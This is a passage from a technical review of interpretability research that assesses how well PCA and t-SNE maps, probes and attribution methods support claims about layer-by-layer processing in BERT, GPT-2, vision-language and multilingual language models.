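One of the study's two examples is a question about a common punishment in the UK and Ireland, and the answer in the text is "detention". In an early layer, words about schools form one cluster and words about countries another, as they would in a model that gives each word a fixed vector. Van Aken and colleagues call this semantic clustering. In the middle layers, the clusters reflect the content of the passage instead, and "detention", "schools" and the names of countries that use the punishment are grouped together. In later layers, the words of the question lie among those of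 the sentence that contains the answer, which the researchers call the supporting fact. In the last layer, "detention" is separate from the other words, and most of the earlier clusters are gone.

The bAbI example requires deducing that Emily is afraid of cats, because Emily is a wolf and wolves are afraid of cats. "Emily" joins "wolf" and "wolves" in the second phase, the question joins "Wolves are afraid of cats" in the third, and "cats" separates in the fourth. In their later paper on VisBERT, van Aken and colleagues place the matching of question and fact in the third quarter of the layers.

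The paper describes the two examples as representative and reports the phases in all three datasets, but it gives no count of how many examples went through all four. This makes it hard to tell how regular the sequence is, particularly for HotpotQA, where the model often failed.

### How far the checks support the phases

PCA can hide a separation between clusters but not create one, so the gaps on these maps are real. However, tokens that appear in the same cluster may lie far apart in the full space.

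K-means in the full space could expose that error, and van Aken and colleagues report that its clusters corresponded to the ones they saw. However, they chose *k* for each layer from the number of clusters visible on the PCA map. K-means always returns *k* clusters, so it could not test whether that number was right. It could still have grouped the tokens differently, so the agreement is some evidence for the clusters, though they do not quantify it. The two methods also tend to agree anyway, because k-means minimises squared distances and PCA keeps the directions that contribute most to them. A more independent test would have been to choose *k* by the silhouette score, a measure of how well separated groups are, computed in the full space.

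The separation of the answer in the last layer has a simpler explanation than the other phases. To choose where the answer begins, BERT gives each token $j$ a score that is linear in its last hidden state,

$$z_j = w\cdot h_j + b ,$$

and converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Suppose a text has 300 tokens and all but one have the same score. For the remaining token to get a probability of 0.9, its score must be higher by $\ln(0.9\times 299/0.1)$, or about 7.9. Training therefore pushes the answer away from the other tokens in the direction of $w$. Some separation in the last layer is close to a requirement of the task, and the more informative observation is how early it begins.

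The probes are better evidence that the phases come in this order. Van Aken and colleagues trained classifiers on each layer's hidden states for five tasks. The classifiers could recognise named entities, such as people and places, first. Their accuracy at identifying coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing) and relations between entities peaked in later layers. For SQuAD and bAbI, they were best at telling supporting facts from irrelevant sentences in the upper layers, in line with the third phase. For HotpotQA, the classifier never reached high accuracy at identifying supporting facts, and in the first five layers it predicted the more common label every time.

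They ran the same probes on BERT without fine-tuning. Scores for entities, coreference and relations barely differed, so BERT had most of these abilities before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had more effect in the last layers, where the HotpotQA model lost some of this general information. The SQuAD model recognised question types better than the original from layer 5 onwards, while the bAbI model got worse at it, probably because the rigid bAbI sentences let it find an answer without knowing the type. These scores don't depend on a projection, but they also don't show whether tokens form clusters, since a probe can succeed on tokens that form no visible groups.

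Other patterns in the maps have less support. Van Aken and colleagues say that wrong answers are often recognisable in early layers. In their example, where the model wrongly answered "lectures", the question's tokens had already clustered with the wrong sentence. When the model had little confidence, the tokens often stayed in one cloud or kept their early topical clusters to the end. The researchers knew the outcomes when they made these observations. A fairer test would ask people to predict which answers are wrong using only maps from the early layers.

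At layer 7 of a SQuAD example, the tokens clustered by sentence. Van Aken and colleagues attribute this to the position vectors that BERT adds to the input, whose effect would have to survive seven layers. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) suggests another possibility. It compared attention outputs rather than hidden states, and found that similar pairs were spread over the whole text in the early layers and that similarity within sentences emerged in the final ones. If position vectors were the whole explanation, the grouping would probably be strongest near the input.

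GPT-2 gave partly similar results. In most layers, its first token lay so far from the others that a PCA map showed little else, so van Aken and colleagues had to leave that token out. The map of the last layer then separated the question and the supporting fact from the other sentences. However, "cats" stayed with its sentence, and an irrelevant sentence about sheep was also separated from the rest.

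Researchers still divide models into phases, now often by calculation. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) splits large language models into three functional stages, then refines the middle one, the reasoning layers, using the cosine similarity of hidden states in adjacent layers. In one model the similarity exceeded 95% in layers 23 to 28, and the paper classes such layers as idle. Such a boundary depends on a threshold, but anyone can recompute it, unlike a boundary drawn by eye from maps.

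### Layer roles from attribution

Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, approached the same task without relying on distances between tokens. They fine-tuned BERT-base on SQuAD and on DuoRC, a set with longer passages, and measured how much the predicted answer depended on each word's vector at each layer. Their method, integrated gradients, scales a vector $x$ up from zero and adds up how strongly the prediction responds along the way:

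$$\mathrm{IG}_\ell(x) = x\odot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_\ell(\alpha x)}{\partial x}\,d\alpha .$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the part of the network from layer $\ell$ to the answer. Ramnath and colleagues approximated the integral with 50 steps, took the length of the resulting vector as the word's importance, and looked at the five most important passage words in each layer.

| Share of the top five words | SQuAD, first layer | SQuAD, last layer | DuoRC, first layer | DuoRC, last layer |
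|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the answer | 27.0% | 34.6% | 35.1% | 44.4% |
| Words that also occur in the question | 22.9% | 12.0% | 17.9% | 6.0% |
| Words within five places of the answer | 9.5% | 13.7% | 27.5% | 33.7% |

As in the four phases, the emphasis moves towards the answer in deeper layers. Ramnath and colleagues infer that question and passage interact mainly in the initial layers, while van Aken and colleagues see the question join its supporting fact late. Both can be right, because words can influence the answer early without their vectors lying close together until later. The attributions also show no sudden moment of answer extraction, since the answer's share was already 27% at the first layer and rose by less than eight points on SQuAD. The words around the answer are a less reliable sign of a layer's role. Ramnath and colleagues describe their share as growing steadily,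 but on DuoRC it dropped to 15.9% in the second-to-last layer before jumping to 33.7%.

They also drew t-SNE maps of one SQuAD example, which asks how many times the Broncos, an American football team, had appeared in the Super Bowl. The answer is "eight", and the passage contains another number, "four". In the first layer, numbers, team names and common function words form separate groups. By layer 4, counting from 0, words from the question, the answer and its surroundings have mixed. From layer 9, the answer stands apart from most words, as in the PCA maps, but the question words have moved away from the supporting words, whereas van Aken and colleagues describe them as close together. The disagreement is difficult to interpret because it rests on one example in each case and two different projections.

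"Four" stays close to "eight" in all 12 layers, and BERT still answers correctly. Ramnath and colleagues could not find the layer where it distinguishes the two. The scoring formula shows how this is possible. The odds of "eight" against "four" as the start of the answer depend only on

$$z_{\text{eight}}-z_{\text{four}} = w\cdot(h_{\text{eight}}-h_{\text{four}}) .$$

If $w$ has length 2 and the two hidden states are 3 units apart along it, the difference is 6 and the odds are about 400 to 1. If most tokens are 20 units apart, a t-SNE map would still draw "four" and "eight" as close neighbours. So two tokens can be close on a map, or in the full space, without the model treating them as interchangeable.

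The same pattern appeared across 799 SQuAD questions that ask how much or how many. The share of a passage's numerical words that made the top five rose from 5.6% in the first layer to 15.5% in the last. BERT still answered 87% of these questions exactly right, despite the growing weight on numbers that could have misled it.

### Restaurant and laptop reviews in InterpreT

InterpreT's first case study is about finding aspect terms, the things a review comments on. Lal and colleagues compare two versions of BERT trained for this task on laptop reviews and tested on restaurant reviews. One, LIBERT, receives information about sentence structure from a separate grammar parser. The baseline has the same size and design but no parser. LIBERT reached an F1 score of 0.5143, against 0.4254 for the baseline. F1 combines the share of a model's chosen terms that are correct with the share of all correct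 terms that it finds.

In the t-SNE map of the baseline's last layer, restaurant and laptop terms form clearly separate regions, but in LIBERT's map some restaurant terms lie among the laptop terms. Lal and colleagues coloured the map by F1 score and found that the model did well on the sentences these overlapping terms came from. They conclude that LIBERT has overcome the gap between the two domains for these examples.

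The model's design had predicted such an overlap before anyone drew the map. LIBERT comes from Pereg, Korat and Wasserblat (2020), in *Syntactically Aware Cross-Domain Aspect and Opinion Terms Extraction*, who called it SA-EXAL. They added an extra attention component to each layer, so that the update becomes

$$h_{\ell+1} = \mathrm{LN}\big(h_\ell + \mathrm{SA}(h_\ell) + \mathrm{SA}_{\text{parse}}(h_\ell)\big),$$

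where $\mathrm{SA}$ is BERT's ordinary attention and $\mathrm{SA}_{\text{parse}}$ steers each token towards the word it depends on grammatically. In "the display is absolutely wonderful" and "the cheesecake was simply wonderful", both nouns depend on "wonderful". Each therefore receives a contribution computed largely from that word, which should bring "display" and "cheesecake" closer together. *Opinion-based Relational Pivoting* later analysed review data to support the two assumptions behind this idea, that people use similar opinion words in different domains and that the links between those words and the aspects also carry over.

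A map that agrees with a prediction made in advance deserves more weight than a pattern noticed afterwards. Overlap within one map also depends on which points are neighbours, which t-SNE aims to preserve. But Lal and colleagues do not measure the overlap. One could do so by counting, for both models, how many of each restaurant term's ten nearest neighbours in the full space are laptop terms. If LIBERT's count were higher, the overlap would be real. It would be harder to establish whether the overlap causes the better scores, because terms that are easy to recognise might both move towards the other domain and get high scores.

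The choice of domains in InterpreT is also not typical. Pereg and colleagues tested six transfers between restaurant, laptop and device reviews, for aspect terms and opinion words, and averaged over three divisions of the data with three training runs each. LIBERT beat the baseline in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Its largest gain was 6.44 points, from 48.23 to 54.67, in the transfer that InterpreT displays. For aspect terms in the transfer from laptops to devices, the gain was 0.59 points, and a pair of maps for that case might look much more alike. InterpreT reports a gap of 8.9 points but does not report how much it varies between runs.

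Lal and colleagues also found that the extra attention component followed grammatical relations strongly only in layers 2, 3, 4 and 11, although the parser gave it the same information in every layer. If this component produces the overlap, the domains should move closer together around those layers. The published maps cover only the final layer, so they cannot show whether this happens.

### Fred, George and "he"

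InterpreT's other case study uses the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences in which a small change alters what a pronoun refers to. Lal and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on it and give a pair of examples in which Fred stays in with the television while George is out shopping for food. Only the ending differs:

- "After an hour he got back."
- "After an hour he got up."

"He" is George in the first and Fred in the second. The model judges each name separately, so it can accept both or neither.

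| Ending | Does "he" mean Fred? | Does "he" mean George? |
|---|---|---|
| "got back" | no (correct) | yes (correct) |
| "got up" | yes (correct) | yes (wrong) |

In the last layer's t-SNE map, "he" and "George" almost coincide for both sentences. "Fred" lies far from "he" in the first and much closer in the second. The map thus matches the model's predictions, including the wrong one, which is consistent with Lal and colleagues' claim that BERT brings together terms it *predicts* to be coreferent. A map that put "George" far from "he" in the second sentence would have counted against this claim.

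Their general claim that this happens across the whole dataset in BERT's final layers is based on InterpreT's curves of average t-SNE distance. Within the last layer, the lower average for pairs the model accepts is moderate evidence that they are also closer in the full space, though a few pairs in remote clusters can raise an average considerably. The curves are much weaker evidence that the gap *develops* in the late layers, because each layer's map has its own scale.

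The claim is easy to recompute without t-SNE. For each layer $\ell$, let $D_\ell^{\text{acc}}$ be the average full-space distance between the terms of accepted pairs, $D_\ell^{\text{rej}}$ the average for rejected pairs, and $D_\ell^{\text{all}}$ the average between all terms in the pool. Then

$$G_\ell = \frac{D_\ell^{\text{rej}}-D_\ell^{\text{acc}}}{D_\ell^{\text{all}}}$$

gives the gap relative to the overall spread of the terms. If all three averages are 20 at layer 6, the gap is 0. If they are 15 for accepted pairs, 21 for rejected pairs and 20 overall at layer 12, the gap is 0.3, and the late convergence is real. A gap that stays near 0.3 from the first layer to the last would mean that the convergence came from the maps. The same calculation on BERT before fine-tuning would show whether it learned the behaviour from the Winograd sentences, as InterpreT's curves show only the fine-tuned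 model.

Even a real gap could come from the type of noun phrase. If the model accepts personal names more often than phrases like "the trophy", and names are generally closer to "he", accepted pairs will have shorter distances regardless of reference. Sentence pairs like the one above can control for this because the names stay the same. One can check whether the distance from "Fred" to "he" is shorter in the version where the model's prediction changes from no to yes.

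No one appears to have published this recomputation for InterpreT's model, but related work makes the claim plausible. Before BERT, *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018) resolved pronouns in several language models by choosing the earlier noun with the most similar vector. It first subtracted the average vector of the pronoun's own phrase to remove local grammar. The best layers, near the top of each model, were right 52% to 57% of the time, well above the baseline. *Picking BERT's Brain* (2020) reported that BERT's vector for a pronoun reflects the pronoun's antecedent more than another noun in the sentence.

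Ordinary distance may still miss part of what a model uses. *Does the Objective Matter?* (2020) trained RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, to resolve a pronoun by choosing the candidate with the more similar vector. The similarity function, $v^\top\tanh(Wx+Uy)$, has its own learned weights, so the model can match "he" with "George" even if another word is nearer by ordinary distance. A gap of zero in $G_\ell$ would therefore not prove that BERT fails to encode the reference.

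Michel, Attali and Epure (2026) ran the closest recent test in *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*. They trained ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, to identify the speakers of quotations in 22 English novels, and found that its vectors could already link two mentions of the same character before fine-tuning. Training the model on many quotations at once preserved these links over long stretches of text better than training it on each quotation separately. On this task, fine-tuning mainly affected how much of an existing ability the model kept. Some of the closeness between "he" and "George" that Lal and colleagues credit to the final layers of InterpreT's fine-tuned BERT may likewise have existed before fine-tuning.

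## Case studies of vision-language and generative models

Since 2022, researchers have also drawn t-SNE maps for vision-language and generative models. VL-InterpreT follows single words and pieces of an image, while InterpreT follows only words. The 2025 and 2026 studies of generative models mostly colour the points by language or token type and compare whole groups.

### A word and its nearest image patch

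In *VL-InterpreT*, Aflalo, Liu and colleagues (2022) demonstrated their tool on KD-VLP, a Transformer that processes words and image patches (small pieces of a picture) in one sequence. Attention runs among words, among patches, and in both directions between the two. The main test was Visual Commonsense Reasoning, a set of 290,000 multiple-choice questions about 110,000 movie scenes.

The team ran the model on 100 examples and saved its attention weights and hidden states. They removed stop words (common words such as "the") and background patches such as wall or ground, then fitted a separate t-SNE map to the remaining hidden states before the first layer and after each layer. The display shows the tokens of one selected example, with words in red and patches in blue. When the user clicks a word, the program searches all 100 examples for the nearest image patch and marks it with a green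 star.

In the published example, a girl runs towards a man and a woman in a garden, and the text contains the word "plants". At layer 11, the nearest patch came from a different picture and also showed plants. Aflalo and colleagues take this and the example's attention patterns as evidence that the model represents the concept similarly in words and images.

They do not state whether the program finds the nearest patch in the full 768-dimensional space or on the map. If it searches the full space, t-SNE affects only how the match is displayed. If it searches the map, the match may be an accident of the layout, particularly when words and patches form separate regions and every patch is far from the word. A user could show that the program searches the full space by finding a word that has another patch closer to it on the map than the green star, because a search on the map would have chosen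 that patch.

Even a match in the full space would be weak evidence. Some patch is always the nearest, however far away, so the star alone doesn't show that the word and the patch are close. The match could also be luck. If, say, 5% of the remaining patches show plants, drawing a random patch for each of 12 layers would give at least one match 46% of the time. The example shows that a match across pictures can occur, but not how often.

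One could answer that by checking, for every word that names something visible, whether the nearest patch shows it, and comparing the success rate with that of random patches. Aflalo and colleagues had a suitable tool for labelling patches, a program that outlines the people in a picture. They used it to test attention instead, correlating each outline with the model's attention between the image and the word for that person. The average correlation was below 0.1 in early layers and above 0.5 in middle and later ones. This measurement does not depend on the t-SNE map, but two tokens can attend strongly to each other without having similar hidden states.

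In its description of the tool, Intel makes the broader claim that words and patches for the same concept move closer together in deeper layers. Comparing distances across separate t-SNE maps can't establish this, because each map has its own scale. Ranking patches by their full-space distance from a word would work better. If the plant patches typically ranked 2,000th among 5,000 patches for "plants" at layer 1, and 50th at layer 11, the claim would hold for that word.

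### What changes in a causal model

Two years later, the same team presented *LVLM-Interpret* (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024), a tool for large vision-language models. Most such models are causal, like GPT-2, so each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If the picture comes first in the prompt, its patches have the same hidden states whatever question follows. The word "plants" in the question can take up information from a patch of leaves, but not the other way round. In KD-VLP, the word and the patch can move towards each other.

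If 300 prompts begin with the same 20 tokens, those tokens have identical hidden states in all 300 prompts at every layer of a causal model. When an analyst pools all the tokens and runs t-SNE at a perplexity of 30, each shared token has 299 exact copies, more than enough to fill its neighbourhood. The map then shows 20 tight clumps, from which the analyst learns only that the model is causal. Keeping only one copy of each shared token, or leaving the opening out, avoids this.

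Causal models also make it easier to follow a generated answer word by word. Adding a word leaves the hidden states of all earlier tokens unchanged, whereas in BERT it can change every vector in the text. A researcher therefore doesn't need to recompute the earlier hidden states, although each new word requires a new t-SNE fit.

Only the hidden state at the last token can contain information from the whole prompt. Researchers who want one vector for a text therefore often use the state at that position, where the model also predicts the first word of its answer. Each point on the t-SNE map then represents a whole text, as in T3-Vis.

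### Do languages mix in the middle layers?

*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* contains t-SNE maps for all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and all 28 layers of Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Each point is the hidden state at the last position of a question. The questions come from three sets of logic puzzles and one set of school mathematics problems, in English and in GPT-4 translations into Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi. The paper reports that points cluster by language in layers near the input and output and mix in the layers between, and that PCA and UMAP maps show the same pattern. It does not give the t-SNE perplexity or the number of points per map.

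The mixing is not an artifact of t-SNE, because it also appeared when the study measured cosine similarity in the full space. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. For logic puzzles in Llama, the average similarity between the English and Chinese versions of the same question was 0.58 at the first layer, 0.85 at the thirteenth and 0.36 at the last. Different questions in the same language became less similar towards the middle layers and more similar towards the end.

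The pattern may be weaker with ordinary prompts, because the researchers placed the answer options before the question, which made the similarities more pronounced. The separation at the end is also partly built into the task, since a model that answers in Chinese has to produce a Chinese word at the last position.

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, covered more languages but fewer layers. They mapped layers 0, 16 and 32 of Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, and added maps for five other models. They used 997 samples in each of 31 languages (30,907 in total) from a collection of parallel translations. In the early and late layers, languages with similar features or similar amounts of training data lay near one another but barely overlapped. At layer 16, many languages overlapped, including unrelated ones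 such as Chinese and French. Most of the overlapping languages had plenty of training data, while several others stayed apart.

Wilie and colleagues repeated the maps at four perplexities, which few such studies report doing:

| Perplexity | Layer 0 | Layer 16 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (main maps) | Japanese and Chinese overlap | many languages overlap | little overlap |
| 5 | no change reported | Danish, Swedish and Ukrainian join | Bengali and Sinhala overlap, as do Czech and Polish |
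| 30 | no overlap at all | Danish, Swedish and Ukrainian join | no change reported |
| 50 | German and English overlap instead | the same three join, Cantonese drops out | no change reported |

They conclude that the pattern comes from the model and not from a particular setting. That's fair for the contrast between the middle layer and the other two, which appears at every setting, but less convincing for single pairs of languages. German and English overlap at layer 0 in the map at perplexity 50 but not in the map at 30, so a reader who saw only the first map might try to explain an overlap that depends on the setting.

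The number of translations also affects how to interpret the perplexity. If the maps include every sample, they contain 30 translations of each sentence. At a perplexity of 5, a sentence's neighbourhood can consist entirely of its translations, but at a perplexity of 50 it must include sentences with other meanings.

### Two scores from the full space

To check the maps, Wilie and colleagues designed a score that counts languages among a sentence's nearest neighbours in the full space. For a language $\ell$, $B_\ell$ is the share of its sentences whose ten nearest neighbours include at least five other languages, and $R_\ell$ is the share of all other languages that turn up in any of its neighbourhoods. The Interlingual Local Overlap is their harmonic mean,

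$$\mathrm{ILO}_\ell = \frac{2\,B_\ell R_\ell}{B_\ell+R_\ell} .$$

If 60% of English sentences have such mixed neighbourhoods, and 27 of the other 30 languages appear in at least one of them, the score is $2(0.6)(0.9)/1.5 = 0.72$.

They applied it to Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B before and after training each model on mathematics problems in a single language. After training, the score fell from about the fourth layer onward in Llama and the sixth in Gemma, and the overlaps on the t-SNE maps shrank. When they kept the first 12 layers of Llama fixed during training, the score held up, the overlaps largely remained, and average accuracy across 11 languages was 23.1% instead of 17.7%. The maps and the full-space score showed the same effects of a deliberate change to the models, which is better support than agreement on a single unmodified model.

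However, the score does not depend on what the neighbouring sentences mean. A model that placed sentences at random would also score high, because every neighbourhood would contain a mixture of languages. Similarly, overlap on a map shows that English and Indonesian sentences share a region, but not that each English sentence lies beside its translation.

Their other measure does use translations. It correlates the values of each hidden-state coordinate for the same sentences in two languages, then averages the correlations over all coordinates. In the middle layers, the average correlation between languages exceeded 0.5 in Gemma-2. In Aya Expanse, it exceeded 0.5 only for pairs with plenty of training data and pairs from the same region. Gemma-2's map also showed more overlap, so maps and measurements ranked the two models the same way. But correlation ignores constant differences, so adding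 one fixed vector to the hidden state of every French sentence would leave the correlations unchanged, even if it moved French far from English.

### Languages that mix and remain separable

Such constant differences seem to exist. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), probes identified the language of a text with over 90% accuracy at every layer of six models except the input embedding. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct exceeded 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards. So probes can easily identify the language in the same middle layers where languages mix on the maps.

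BERT's phrase clusters and grammar probes diverged in a similar way. To see how this can happen, suppose translations of a sentence are 3 units apart, always in the same direction, and sentences with different meanings are about 20 units apart. The nearest neighbour of a French sentence is then its English translation, so t-SNE will mix the two languages, but a linear probe along that direction can still separate them perfectly. If the offset grows to 40 units in a later layer, the nearest neighbours of a French sentence will all be French and the map will split in two, while the probe's accuracy stays the same. The maps therefore show how much language contributes to distance compared with content.

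Two other studies suggest that language contributes much less in the middle layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) compared parallel sentences with unrelated ones and found the largest gap in cosine similarity in the middle layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) examined the features a model uses in its computations and found that most were specific to one language in early and late layers but shared between languages in the middle. Determiners and prepositions, however, stayed largely specific to their language.

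*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) found that languages form well-defined clusters even in layers that earlier work had described as less language-specific. The study ran 400,000 sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French through a 16-layer model and measured each sentence's distance in the full space to the average vector of each language. In a language-neutral layer, the three versions of a sentence would be equally far from a given average, but the measured distances differed. The disagreement with earlier work may come partly from the choice of vector. This study averaged over all the tokens of a sentence, so every word of a French sentence contributed, while the maps of Llama-3 and Qwen2 used only the last position.

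Content seems to matter more relative to language in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. The common description of the middle layers as "language-agnostic" is too strong.

### One layer and thousands of tokens

Some recent studies use t-SNE on a single layer. *Superposition in Transformers* (2025) mapped layer 4 of a model that blends a base model with its fine-tuned version. The blended hidden states lay near the base model's for English inputs and near the fine-tuned model's for French inputs. This shows that the blend worked as intended at that layer, but a single-layer map doesn't show how the states change from layer to layer.

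*Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) maps only the final layer of Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct. The researchers added 16 artificial tokens, called latent tokens, after each prompt. In the first stage of training, neither the prompt's words nor the answer could attend to the image, so visual information could reach the answer only through the latent tokens. The second stage restored normal attention. The map shows every latent, image and text token from 50 examples of each of six visual tasks, coloured by type. The paper gives no t-SNE settings.

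Most latent tokens lay in the same region as the image tokens, but some formed a separate, compact cluster. Li and colleagues suggest that the first group aligns with the model's visual features and that the second has learned something more specialised.

Their experiments outside the map are strong evidence that latent tokens carry visual information. On a task of choosing which of two boxes fits an object better, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 76.2% when they removed the latent tokens. When the model had access to the image only through these tokens, it still reached 70.5%. Under the same restriction, a control model with the same extra tokens but without the first stage of training scored 43.4%, no better than guessing. However, these tests used a model trained only on that task, while the map comes from a model trained on all six. They also don't test whether latent and image tokens have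 similar hidden states.

The final layer is an odd place to look for what latent tokens contribute. In a causal Transformer, an earlier token can affect the answer only through attention, and the last layer's attention uses the previous layer's output. Whatever the last layer adds to a latent or image token therefore never reaches the answer, except possibly at the position just before the answer begins. Text tokens differ because the language model was originally trained to predict the next word from their final states. Latent and image tokens might share a region only because the model never learned to predict words from either. A map of the control model would help test this. If its useless latent tokens also lay among the image tokens, the overlap would not be a sign of visual content.

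The size of the pool also makes the compact cluster harder to interpret. With 16 latent tokens in each of 300 examples, the map contains 4,800 latent points, and each of the 16 tokens appears 300 times. At a perplexity of 30, all of a latent token's neighbours could be the same token in other examples. The cluster might then consist of only one or two of the 16 tokens, grouped by their position in the prompt rather than by information about the pictures. Colouring the latent points by token number, from 1 to 16, and then by task would show which explanation fits better.

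## Comparing positions between layers: pooled and aligned maps

A map of one layer can show which tokens lie close together, but not how far a token moves from one layer to the next. Showing that movement requires positions that are comparable across layers. A pooled map uses a single projection fitted to the hidden states of all layers together. Aligned maps use one projection per layer, but the researcher rotates or constrains them so that a token stays near its earlier position where the data allow. Both methods assume that a vector from layer 3 can be meaningfully compared with one from layer 9, and researchers disagree about whether it can.

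### Whether the layers share a space

Van Aken and colleagues argued in 2019 that BERT "can transform the vector space freely throughout its layers". If so, the 200th coordinate of a hidden state might stand for one thing after layer 3 and something unrelated after layer 9. The distance between hidden states from the two layers would then mean little, so they compared tokens only within a layer.

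Singh (2023) takes the opposite view in *Analyzing Transformer Dynamics as Movement through Embedding Space*, arguing that coordinates must have the same meaning in every layer because a Transformer adds vectors from different layers together in its residual stream. The model also scores each candidate word by multiplying the last hidden state by that word's vector, which usually comes from the input embedding table. Singh thinks neither operation would be coherent if each layer used the coordinates in its own way, and concludes that all layers work at the same level of abstraction. Dar and colleagues likewise treat any layer's hidden state as if it were the last layer's output and compare it with the vocabulary, which is the idea behind the logit lens.

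Singh's argument proves less than it claims. Two vectors can be added if they have the same number of coordinates, whether or not those coordinates keep their meaning. Suppose a layer turns every hidden state by a quarter circle, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). It can do this by adding (−4, 2). For any rotation $R$,

$$Rh = h + (R-I)h ,$$

where $I$ leaves a vector as it is. The sum is perfectly valid, yet each direction now has a different role. What van Aken and colleagues describe is therefore possible in principle, provided the layer can compute the difference $(R-I)h$. Whether trained models do anything like this is an empirical question.

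The evidence is mixed on whether hidden states move to a new space between layers. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, report that the average length of GPT-2's hidden states grows more than 100-fold through the layers, and that the hidden states after layer 1 are nearly perpendicular to the input embeddings. These results could reflect a move to a new space, but addition within the same space can also produce them. If an input embedding has length 3 and layer 1 adds a perpendicular vector of length 60, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is $3/\sqrt{3^2+60^2}$, or about 0.05, even though the sum still contains the input embedding unchanged.

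Dar and colleagues took two BERT models trained from different random starting weights and expressed the weights of both in terms of their vocabularies. Layer *i* of one model aligned well with layer *i* of the other, so a common space could describe the layers of both models and still keep the layers distinguishable.

The spaces of different layers are somewhat related, but a direction doesn't necessarily keep the same meaning throughout the model. In a pre-norm model such as GPT-2, comparing coordinates between layers is at least arithmetically valid, because the difference between two of a token's hidden states is exactly what the layers in between added.

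### Separate maps and separate regions

t-SNE fits separate maps independently, so Lal and colleagues' phrase "disjoint t-SNE spaces" describes the maps rather than the model. To find out whether two layers occupy different regions, a researcher has to compare their hidden states in the full space, or at least project them together.

Four researchers did both in an informal experiment with GPT-2, posted online in March 2024. They cut 400 texts to 50 tokens each and pooled the vectors from all layers, giving 240,000 hidden states, or 260,000 points with the input embeddings. On the PCA map, the last layer lay far from the rest because its vectors were much longer. After the researchers normalised the vectors, the points drifted steadily from layer to layer. The t-SNE map was cluttered, with only hints of this trend, and UMAP did not show it. The researchers continued with PCA because it showed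 the pattern they were looking for, which makes the PCA map weaker evidence than if they had chosen the method in advance.

They also trained a linear classifier to identify the layer from the full vector, so this test did not depend on a map. Its accuracy reached 92% in the best case. For GPT-2 XL, where the classifier had to choose among 49 possibilities, it was about 60%, against 2% for guessing. One set-up with GPT-2 medium received closer study:

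| Test with GPT-2 medium | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Film reviews, vectors unchanged | 83% |
| The four most prominent coordinates masked | 83% |
| News articles, classifier trained on film reviews | 66% |
| All vectors scaled to length 1, classifier retrained | 64% |

A vector's length evidently helps to identify its layer, but it is not the only clue, since guessing among 25 possibilities would give 4% accuracy. The other clues seem to be spread over many coordinates.

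The researchers concluded that vectors from different layers lie in different subspaces. A subspace is the set of all vectors formed by combining certain directions, such as a plane through the origin. A linear classifier's success at telling layers apart can't establish this, because a shift in the mean between layers is enough for it to succeed.

To see why, suppose every layer has the same cloud of hidden states in 768 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and each layer moves the whole cloud by 4 units along one fixed direction. All layers then vary in the same directions. Two random tokens in the same layer are typically $\sqrt{2\times 768}$, or about 39, units apart, so a shift of 4 is comparatively small. Yet a classifier with a boundary halfway between two adjacent layers will be right about 98% of the time, because the boundary is two standard deviations from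 each mean.

The converse also holds. Take logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, with $n$ hidden states from each layer. When all its weights are zero, the gradient of its loss for layer $\ell$ is

$$n\,(\mu-\mu_\ell),$$

where $\mu_\ell$ is the mean of that layer and $\mu$ the mean of all layers. If all the means are equal, the gradient is zero. The loss has no other, lower valley, so the best such classifier only guesses. That would be true even if one layer's vectors lay along the x-axis and another's along the y-axis. High accuracy is therefore evidence that the means differ, but it doesn't show whether the subspaces do.

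Song and Zhong's analysis suggests a better test. They split each hidden state into four parts,

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t} ,$$

namely the layer's overall mean, an average effect of position $t$, an average effect of text $c$, and a remainder. A researcher could subtract $\mu$ from every hidden state in its layer and then compare the directions in which the remaining vectors vary. If those directions differed between layers, the claim about subspaces would have real support.

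The invented clouds also suggest why PCA and t-SNE disagreed about GPT-2. With 13 clouds spaced 4 units apart, the variance is 225 along the direction of the shift and 1 in every other direction. PCA would put that direction on its first axis and show a clear drift by layer. In t-SNE, a token's closest neighbours would be its own vectors from nearby layers, 4, 8 or 12 units away, while other tokens would be about 39 units away. The map would tend to keep each token's vectors together and mix the colours of the layers. Both maps would accurately show part of the data's structure, although real hidden states also change in other ways between layers.

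### One projection for all layers

The study of GPT-2 and Llama in ICLR Blogposts used a single PCA for all layers. For GPT-2, it ran 128 passages of 1,024 tokens each from old books, and for Llama, 64 passages of 2,048 tokens. (It names the model as GPT-2 Large but numbers its blocks from 0 to 11, which fits the smallest GPT-2.) The procedure for the layer maps had four steps:

1. Leave out the first token of each passage, whose vectors are unusually long.
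2. Scale every remaining vector to length 1.
3. Fit PCA to the vectors from all layers together.
4. Average the vectors over passages or over positions, and plot the averages on the PCA axes.

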